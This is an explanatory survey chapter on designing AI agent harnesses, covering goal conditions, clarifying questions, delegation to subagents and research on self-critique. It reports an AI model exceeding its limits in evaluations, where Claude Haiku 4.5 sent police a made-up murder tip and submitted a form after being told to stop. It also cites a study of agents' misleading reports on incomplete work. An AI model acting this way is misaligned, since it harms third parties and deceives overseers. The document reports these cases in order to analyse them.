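Anthropic's evidence for the harness comes mainly from comparing two runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on the video game request. A single agent produced a program whose games didn't respond to input, while the harness produced one with a playable game. But the harness cost more than 20 times as much, and it also added a planner and a separate evaluator, so it's unclear how much the contracts contributed. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the work at the end. It kept the planner, because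 without one the generator started building before it had written a specification and produced fewer features. A written standard for the whole job seems to have stayed useful even after the newer model no longer needed a separate agreement for each part.

Anthropic also wrote criteria for web design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer. It replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with criteria for coherence, originality, craft and usability, and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Criteria that a generator can read therefore work partly as instructions, even when their author meant them only for grading.

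### Asking for what is missing

Two agents can agree on a detailed contract for something the user never wanted, since neither knows more about the user's wishes than the request contains. When a detail is missing, an agent can look it up, guess or ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much asking helps. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects with tests that decide whether a fix works. GPT-4o shortened the reports, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. The agents worked from the full report, from the shortened report alone, or from the shortened report with the chance to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing.

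Unless explicitly prompted to ask questions, the agents went ahead with the information they had, even when a lot was missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore required the agents to interact when measuring how much interaction helped. Interaction raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% relative to working from the shortened report alone. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Every model still did significantly worse than with the full report.

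Most of the six models were bad at deciding whether to ask questions, and making questions compulsory removes that decision. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling shortened reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Changing the prompt helped only a little. So telling an agent to ask when it is unsure is not enough if it can't recognise when something is missing.

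Agents also asked for things they could have found themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained file locations from the user on 12% of the problems and solved 67% of those, compared with 61% of the rest. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% of the problems where it obtained locations and 55% of the others. In its trajectories, the researchers saw it receive a location from the user and then search the code for it anyway. Each pair of figures compares different problems, so the user's answers may not explain the small gaps. But asking for a file's location uses up a turn in which the agent could have asked what the code should do, which it can't look up. Similarly, the airline's agent can look up the fare and the cabin but has to ask whether the traveller would accept a flight that lands on Sunday.

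The benefit of asking may be smaller in practice. Real users will probably be less helpful than the simulated one, which had access to the full report, and the shortened reports contained less concrete detail than the vague reports people actually write. The models have also since been replaced. *Asking What Matters* (2026) looks more closely at which questions are worth asking. It limits the agent to one round of questions, measures how different types of information affect success, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions.

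The user may not be there to answer questions during a long run, so the best time for the agent to ask them is before the run starts. Codex can interview the user and draft a goal for them to correct. For questions that come up later, OpenAI recommends specifying in the goal when the agent should stop because it is blocked, and having it report what input it needs.

### Forbidden actions and permitted ones

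The constraints in a goal are often a list of things the agent must not do, and such a list can be incomplete. In a July 2026 test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's instructions from Anthropic's report. Those instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, giving out personal details and any "destructive" submission, but they had no general ban on sending forms.

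One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. On 18 July the model submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The police department said the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The tip is one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes their real-world impact as minimal.

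Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argued in PhillyVoice that the model had treated anything not on the list of forbidden actions as acceptable. She wrote that a person told not to log in or buy anything would still know not to send the police an invented eyewitness account. This is plausible, but a single incident can't establish how the model used the list. A false tip is also arguably "destructive", in which case the instructions did cover it and the model misjudged the tip. The task also encouraged the mistake, because submitting a tip is an obvious example task to complete on a page with a tip form.

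Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. With a list of permitted actions, anything the author forgot is off limits. "You may read any page, but submit forms only on our practice site" would have ruled out the tip even if nobody had thought of the police. The disadvantage is that the agent must also stop and ask about harmless steps the author forgot, and someone has to answer. OpenAI's advice includes a rule of this kind: "Use only the checkout service, benchmark fixtures, and related tests."

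A model can still break a rule that covers the case exactly. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another evaluation, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Better wording would hardly have helped, since the model was wrong about what the button would do. It is safer for the harness to block actions that can't be undone. Anthropic has since extended its cutoff of internet access to all internal evaluations.

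### The airline's condition, from poor to good

Suppose the airline's harness had a `/goal` command like Claude Code's. A first attempt at the traveller's request might be:

`/goal The traveller's flight change is sorted out`

An evaluator might accept a polite goodbye as proof. A second attempt at least has an end state:

`/goal The flight is on Saturday and the refund has been paid`

But this leaves the same details unspecified as the traveller's own sentence, and the agent's announcement could count as evidence. It also doesn't allow for a justified refusal. If the ticket is basic economy and the agent correctly refuses to change it, the evaluator may return "not yet met", and the agent then starts another turn with an instruction to do what the policy forbids.

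A better condition needs facts that aren't in the traveller's sentence, such as the flight number and the fares. The agent should therefore look up the reservation and put its questions to the traveller before anyone writes the condition. If the record shows basic economy, the agent refuses and there is no goal to write. Otherwise it can draft something like this:

```text
/goal Reservation r shows flight HAT001 on 18 May 2024 instead of 17 May,
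and a $3 refund to the card the traveller chose. Show both by calling
get_reservation_details after the last change. The route, cabin and
passengers stay the same. The only permitted change to the database is one
update_reservation_flights call on r, after the traveller has said yes to
the flight, the refund and the card. If HAT001 is full or its price has
risen, change nothing, show the search result and ask the traveller.
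After 20 turns, stop and list what is unfinished.
```

Each part prevents a particular failure:

| Part of the condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Flight, dates and amount | Any Saturday flight and any refund would pass |
| A fresh look at the record | The evaluator might rely on the agent's claim |
| Same route, cabin and passengers | A Saturday flight to Boston would pass |
| One permitted change, after a yes | The agent might alter another booking, or act without approval |
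| What to do if the flight is full or dearer | The agent might pick another flight or charge the traveller more |
| A limit of 20 turns | The agent might keep trying indefinitely |

The evaluator still has only the record that the agent retrieved. Claude Code also lets users run a script after every turn with a Stop hook, which could reread the reservation directly. The script would be less useful for checking the traveller's approval, since someone or something still has to decide whether "sure, I guess" counts as an explicit yes.

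## Splitting the goal and handing out the parts

The airline's goal condition allowed one change to one reservation, so there was little to divide. Building an application or researching a company has many parts, and the agent has to work out what they are and what order to do them in. It can write a full plan before acting, or choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. It can also act as a *lead agent* and give parts of the job to *subagents*, which are separate runs of a model, each with its own prompt.

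A full plan suits a job whose steps are known in advance. A person can read the plan before the agent acts, and the harness can run unrelated steps at the same time. But if an airline agent plans to search for the flight, change the reservation and pay the refund, and the search shows that HAT001 is full on Saturday, the rest of the plan is wrong. An agent that works one step at a time, as in the ReAct loop, can change course because the search result is in its prompt when it generates the next action. However, it may start work without considering the whole job. Delegation suits jobs with parts that don't depend on each other, especially if each part requires reading a lot of text that the lead agent doesn't need to keep.

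### HuggingGPT

Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, described an early system in which one language model planned a job and called other models to do it. ChatGPT did the planning. The workers were specialised models from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models for tasks such as detecting objects or turning text into speech. In one example, a user supplied a picture of a person and asked for a new picture in the same pose, plus a spoken description of it. The system handled this in four stages:

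1. **Task planning.** ChatGPT turned the request into a list of six tasks, including pose detection, image generation and text-to-speech. Each entry gave the task's name, its inputs and the earlier tasks it depended on. The image generator needed a pose that didn't exist yet, so the plan held a placeholder for it.
2. **Model selection.** For each task, the harness found models of the right type, ranked them by number of downloads and put descriptions of the top few in the prompt. ChatGPT picked one.
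3. **Task execution.** The harness ran the chosen models and replaced each placeholder with the real output. Tasks that didn't depend on each other ran in parallel.
4. **Response generation.** ChatGPT received the plan, the list of models and their outputs, and wrote an answer for the user.

Human experts judged the system on 130 requests. When GPT-3.5 controlled the system, they found 78% of the plans and 84% of the model choices reasonable, and the system resolved 63% of the requests. If good plans and good choices were independent, about 66% of requests would have had both, so most of the failures may have come from bad plans or model choices, before any specialised model ran. Planning was harder on a set of 46 complex requests for which experts had written the correct plans. GPT-4 got 41% of the sequential plans right and 58% of the branching ones.

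Shen and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee a feasible plan. None of the four stages revises the plan, so if the pose detector found nobody in the picture, the later tasks would still require a pose as input.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt HuggingGPT's design on a newer model, GPT-4.1, and compared it with a single agent that had the same tools. Over ten benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, reasoning and coding, HuggingGPT's design scored 69.3% and the single agent 76.7%, although the single agent used nearly three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On GAIA, whose questions require searching the web and reading files, HuggingGPT's design scored higher, with 46.7% to the single agent's 37.6%. That result came from a single run, and the single agent scored higher when both used another model, Qwen3-32B. Still,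 it makes sense that a design for calling specialised tools would do better on questions that need several of them.

### Anthropic's planner

Current planners often leave more undecided. Anthropic's planner turned the one-sentence video game request into 16 features spread over ten sprints, but left the generator to choose the technical approach. A generator that chooses its approach as it works can also make mistakes, but it has access to the code and can detect when something breaks.

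The sprints were meant to keep the model coherent over a long build. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints but kept the planner, and the generator still worked coherently on the music program for over two hours. This is one engineer's account of a few runs, and results may differ on other projects.

Another form of splitting went out of date even sooner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's harness cleared the context from time to time and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". Anyone who inherits a harness should test whether the current model still needs the work to be split the way the harness splits it. Anthropic found it best to remove one component at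 a time, because when it removed more at once it couldn't tell which parts had mattered.

### What a handoff loses

A subagent has only the information in its prompt. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns a branch of mathematical physics into machine-checked proofs. Its subagents can't see the lead agent's conversation, only the instructions, notes and files they receive. The lead agent can attach a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples, so that subagents don't try to prove them.

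Information also gets lost on the way back. In *Delegent* (2026), an expensive model leads and a cheaper one does the delegated work. A search subagent returns an answer, its evidence and a confidence level, but not the underlying tool results. This saves money and keeps the lead model's prompt short, but the lead model can't detect what the subagent leaves out.

Suppose the airline's lead agent asks a subagent to "find a Saturday flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia". The traveller said earlier that she has to arrive by noon, but the lead agent didn't pass that on. The subagent reports that HAT001 has seats at $186 and leaves out the arrival time because the lead agent didn't ask for it. Both agents have done what they were told, but the traveller may miss her appointment.

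Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this loss mathematically. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has C could write the message M themselves and then answer from it just as the recipient would. The best possible use of C therefore can't be worse than the best possible use of M.

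Real models don't use a long context optimally. Tran and Kiela point out that once an agent starts to overlook things in its prompt, dividing the work well may recover more of what matters. The inequality also assumes that the message comes entirely from C. A subagent that searches the web or reads files brings in information the lead agent never had, which is usually why it was sent.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of material, with subagents required in half the runs and prohibited in the other half. The agents covered more of the material when they had to delegate, but their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

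### How errors add up

Long jobs are risky even when each step is reliable. If a job has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If delegation adds five handoffs to a 20-step task, and each step and handoff is 98% reliable, the chance of finishing correctly falls from about 67% to about 60%. Checks that catch and repair 30% of the errors would cut each step's failure rate from 2% to 1.4%, which raises the chance of finishing the original 20 steps correctly to only 0.986^20, or about 75%. To reach 90%, the checks would have to repair about 74% of the errors.

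These figures depend on the steps being independent, which they rarely are. If the agent picks the wrong reservation, the search, the change and the refund all go wrong together. When errors cluster like this, fewer runs fail than you would get by multiplying the per-step rates. At one extreme, every error falls in the same 2% of runs and the other 98% are perfect. At the other, no two errors share a run, so 40% of runs contain one. An average of 98% per step is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 60% to 98%.

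Steps also differ in difficulty. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills, so the twentieth step may be less reliable than the first. But some errors do no lasting harm, because the tool returns an error message and the agent tries again. The assumption is probably least safe for the checks, because a check that relies on the agent's misreading of the request will catch none of the errors that follow from it.

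### Why teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure in records of actual runs. Six experts read 150 trajectories from five multi-agent systems and listed the types of failure they found, without fixing the categories beforehand. Three of them then labelled trajectories separately and refined the definitions until they largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's o1 model then applied the list to 1,642 trajectories from seven systems. Its labels had a kappa of 0.77 with those of the human experts.

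The list has 14 failure types in three categories. Adding up the figures for each type gives these shares of the failures:

| Category | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
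| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Direct communication failures were rare. Withholding information made up 0.85% of all the failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%. In one case of withholding, an agent handling a phone app didn't tell its supervisor what format the username had to take. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing.

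Many of the more common failures also occur in agents working alone. ReAct got stuck repeating its thoughts and actions, and AutoGPT repeated subtasks. Cemri and colleagues didn't run a single agent on the same tasks, so their shares of each failure type describe how multi-agent systems fail but don't show how much of the failure comes from having several agents.

Cemri and colleagues tested whether better design helps. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive and programmer. A junior agent had been ending conversations without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive the last word raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%, both with the same GPT-4o model. Cemri and colleagues infer that better models alone won't remove these failures, but Anthropic's experience with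 the sprints suggests that at least some problems go away with a better model.

### One agent or several

For a fair comparison, the single agent and the team need the same tools and the same amount of computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set this up for nine models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and the system simply joins their outputs together. A centralised team has a lead agent, a decentralised team debates until it agrees, and a hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the others talk to each other. On five of the benchmarks, the average success rates were:

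| Benchmark | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, independent teams did slightly better than a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse.

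The runs show why the results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. In the financial tasks, by contrast, the agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately, and the lead agent combined their findings.

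Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their own results include exceptions. Teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it was only 34.4%. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held out for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates.

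They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in each trajectory, not how much more often the teams fail. The teams' failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's, and the amplification figure didn't significantly predict performance after controlling for the other measures.

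Tran and Kiela controlled the amount of reasoning more strictly. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same number of tokens for thinking, and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best multi-agent design 38.0%. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. These questions involved no outside tools, so the result is weak evidence about subagents that fetch new information.

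Combining the agents' work can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues followed 371 arithmetic problems through ChatEval, a design in which agents discuss their answers. The discussion made 36 correct answers wrong and corrected 6 wrong ones.

Delegation can help or hurt current models, depending on how they divide the work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has an agent build software for running a language model and scores the income earned per hour of processor time. When the agents had to assign at least five tasks to subagents, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol had rebuilt the reference software's engine. With subagents, it kept the reference design and handed out small patches to agents that couldn't use the graphics processors. It spent 28% of its tool calls on coordination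 and completed 8 full-length test runs, down from 21 when working alone. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Neither model started a subagent when the instructions allowed but did not require it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) reports the same for Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 on two programming tasks. A user who turns on subagents may therefore still get a single agent, though the evidence above suggests this is often no great loss.

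### Can language models plan?

All these designs rely on a language model to produce a workable plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't do this reliably by themselves. They say a model trained to continue text is good at producing something that looks like a plan, but a plan works only if each step is possible after the steps before it. They also argue that the model can't reliably find impossible steps by checking its own plan. They propose that the model suggest plans while external programs test them and send back the errors until a plan passes.

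The older results support them. GPT-4 wrote a block-stacking plan that looked fine, but replaying the actions in a program showed that it put two blocks on top of the same block. With GPT-4 as the planner, HuggingGPT's approach produced the right plan for fewer than half of the complex sequential requests.

Newer models can carry out much longer jobs, such as Claude Opus 4.6's music program and GPT-6.1 Sol's rebuilt engine. But those agents could run their code and see what happened, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 21 full-length tests to learn from. Similarly, an agent in Minecraft finds out at once if it lacks the materials for a recipe. So these successes don't show that a model can write a sound plan without outside feedback, but they make that limitation less important in practice, because an agent that gets good feedback doesn't need a perfect plan.

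The objection still applies where the environment accepts a bad step without returning an error. For example, feedback from the airline's booking function won't show that a change to a basic economy ticket is forbidden, so the harness would need a separate check of the ticket type before making the change.

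## Checking by rereading the work

Someone has to write a separate check of the ticket type, and many requirements are hard to put into a program. Having the model review its own work takes much less effort. In *self-critique*, the model rereads what it has written and judges it without new outside evidence. For example, before the airline's agent sends its last message, the harness could add "Review the conversation above and list anything you got wrong" to the prompt, let the model write its list, and then request a corrected message.

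Most of the best-known research on self-critique appeared between 2022 and 2024 and tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so its numbers are out of date. The mistakes in measuring self-critique are less dated, because anyone who tests a new model can make them again.

### Produce, criticise, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the procedure its standard form:

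1. The model M receives the task x and writes a first version, y₀.
2. The same model receives the task and the latest version, yₜ, with an instruction to criticise it, and writes feedback fₜ.
3. If the feedback contains no corrections, or the loop has reached its limit, the harness returns yₜ.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new version from everything so far, yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ), and the loop goes back to step 2.

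The experiments allowed at most four rounds of criticism and revision. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, criticised it as slow, and replaced it with the formula N(N + 1)/2. The model receives only the instructions, some worked examples, the task and its own text, so any improvement has to come from information it already had.

Rereading its own work is sometimes enough for a model to improve it. When GPT-4 judged its own dialogue replies, it preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the revised reply in 47.6% of cases and the original in 19.7%, with no preference in the rest. But on school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

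The models' feedback rarely identified mistakes in maths. ChatGPT's feedback approved 94% of the answers, although about a quarter of all its answers were wrong. When Madaan and colleagues limited revision to the wrong answers, GPT-3.5's score rose by 4.8 percentage points. They also read 35 failed revisions of maths and code. Of these, 94% failed because the feedback pointed to the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix. In the other 6%, the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

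### Reflexion and its outside signals

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied self-critique to whole runs of an agent. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the harness adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. In a text game, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then tried to use the lamp while at desk 2, which had no effect. In its note, the agent wrote that it should have gone to desk 1 and found the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded.

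The model wrote these notes itself, but it usually learned from outside that it had failed:

- On HotpotQA, the environment compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%.
- In the text game AlfWorld, the environment signalled success. A handwritten rule triggered a note when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts.
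- For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the harness ran them. On the HumanEval programming problems in Python, accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80% to 91%.

One experiment tested the effects of tests and notes separately. On 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt and 68% with both tests and notes. It stayed at 60% with tests alone and fell to 52% with notes alone, because without tests it couldn't tell whether its program already worked and kept editing it. Eight percentage points is only four problems here, so the exact sizes of these differences mean little. Still, the model seems to have diagnosed the failures, while the outside signal from the tests found them.

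### Taking away the answer key

An agent that retries only its wrong answers cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this had inflated several earlier results, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA. They ran the same kind of loop with and without using the correct answers to decide when to retry. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA, this time without access to Wikipedia.

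| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
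| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Nearly all of the rise to 89.7% could have come from using the answer key to identify wrong answers. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a different option at random, then tried another of the remaining options if that was also wrong, it would have fixed half of its wrong answers and reached about 88%.

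Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the other way round. This was partly because of the prompt, which included the instruction "find problems with your answer". For example, one question asked what Terry spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but then called its answer a mistake when it reviewed it. More neutral prompts did less damage, but none produced a real improvement. With the best of them, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on maths fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in a sample of 200.

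Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The requirement to use all of them was not clear in the original prompt, only at the feedback stage. When they put the requirement in the initial prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in its first draft, and self-critique then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

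Each round of review takes two more calls to the model, and those calls are better used to generate independent answers. In a separate test with an older GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues used three calls to get three independent answers and took the most common one. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%, and nine answers raised it to 88.2%. Copies of the model that debated each other reached only 83.0% with nine responses.

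### Puzzles, plans and fallacies

School maths problems are a weak test of self-critique because models already solve most of them and may have seen the answers in training. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) instead used puzzles that a short program can check with certainty. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions. GPT-4 tried 100 instances of each, with up to 15 rounds of revision.

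| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program replies only "right" or "wrong" | 15 fresh attempts, checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts shows the trouble with graph colouring. GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct, and accepted 30. Only 5 of those 30 (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of the whole set, so its approval was, if anything, evidence against a colouring. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time. Its explanations often cited connections that didn't exist.

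Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 accepted 195 of 500 plans, and 131 of those (about two thirds) were correct, compared with 31% overall. The check was informative enough to raise the success rate from 40% to 55%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little as long as a reliable checker picks out the right answers. The results on three of the puzzles fit this. But in Blocksworld, when the checking program named the first error in the plan, success rose from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. Accurate criticism was useful there, but GPT-4 couldn't supply it.

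Judging a whole solution is hard partly because it contains many steps. *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could judge single steps, using ten faulty and ten sound steps for each of 232 types of fallacy. In one faulty step, the premises are that you can hear if you have a pinna (the visible part of the ear) and that you have no pinna, and the conclusion is that you cannot hear. Most models classified between 60% and 80% of the steps correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 classified 87.7% correctly.

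If GPT-4 judged each step of a ten-step argument independently with 87.7% accuracy, it would get all ten right only about 27% of the time (0.877^10). The models in this test also weren't checking their own steps. GPT-4 had drafted the faulty steps on request and human experts had corrected its drafts, so the results don't show whether a model is worse at finding mistakes it made without noticing.

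### A check that works backwards

Some early results were positive. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a model samples several answers to a question and tests each by working backwards. Suppose a traveller exchanges a $189 ticket for a $186 Saturday flight, and the airline's agent has two candidate refunds, $3 and $375. The second comes from adding the fares instead of subtracting. The harness hides the first fare and asks the model: "The traveller paid X, the new flight costs $186 and the refund is $3. What is X?" The model should answer 189, which matches the original question. With a refund of $375 it should answer 561, which does not match the fare in the question. The system repeats this several times and keeps the candidate with the most matches.

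On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% to 65.1%. The accuracy of the weaker code-davinci-001 rose only from 13.8% to 13.9%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) lists two later methods that also predict part of the question from the answer (Wu and colleagues, 2024; Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

Weng and colleagues' result is compatible with Huang's because the procedures differ. The backward check chooses among existing answers without rewriting them, so it can't produce a new wrong answer. It also checks against a fixed number in the question, whereas Self-Refine relies only on the model's opinion of its answer.

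Extra sampling may explain part of the gain, because the 60.8% comes from one answer per question and the 65.1% from choosing among several. Adding the backward check to majority voting raised the score only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The method is limited to questions that can be worked backwards. It can test the size of the traveller's refund, but not the meaning of "my Friday flight", which contains no number to hide.

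### Models that already check as they go

Reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, often criticise and revise their work within a single response, which makes a separate self-critique step partly redundant. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family of reasoning models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

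To measure what a further check adds, Lu and colleagues define *verifier gain* as

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a harness samples answers until the checker accepts one, its success rate approaches the precision as it is allowed more attempts. In the earlier example with a base rate of 54%, about 84% of the accepted runs were successful, a gain of about 30 percentage points over the base rate. A check that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even if its verdicts are usually right.

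One study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, competition maths and factual questions. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The gain from checking was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger within the family, and largest across families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

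The main reason was that models accepted wrong answers that resembled their own. The more similar the checker's written solutions were to the solver's, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' average accuracy by 35.4 percentage points and made them better at judging answers from other model families, but it also made them accept more of their own errors. This may be because a reasoning model has already found the mistakes it can see, so the ones that remain look right to it.

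Some of the difference between families may be because a strong model's own answers are mostly right, which leaves little room for gain, while the other families include much weaker models with many mistakes to filter out. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much an equally strong model from another family would add. The higher acceptance of wrong answers is harder to explain this way, although a strong model's mistakes are likely to be on harder questions.

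Lu and colleagues tested open models of at most 72 billion parameters on single questions. Their results may not carry over to agents, because larger commercial models may judge themselves better and an agent's trajectory is much longer than a maths solution. However, in the 2026 PDDL experiments, two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also approved their own files more often than the files matched the reference.

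Self-Refine has become a baseline for other methods. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs it for up to ten rounds and keeps the feedback prompts generic, because hints about the task can inflate the results. The paper's own method, Thought-ICS, keeps the part of a solution that has passed the check, whereas this version of Self-Refine starts from scratch.

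### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for self-critique usually rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For some problems this is a mathematical fact, or close to one. A Sudoku solver may have to search through a huge number of possibilities, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at each row, column and box. Graph colouring is similar, because checking a colouring takes one pass over the connections.

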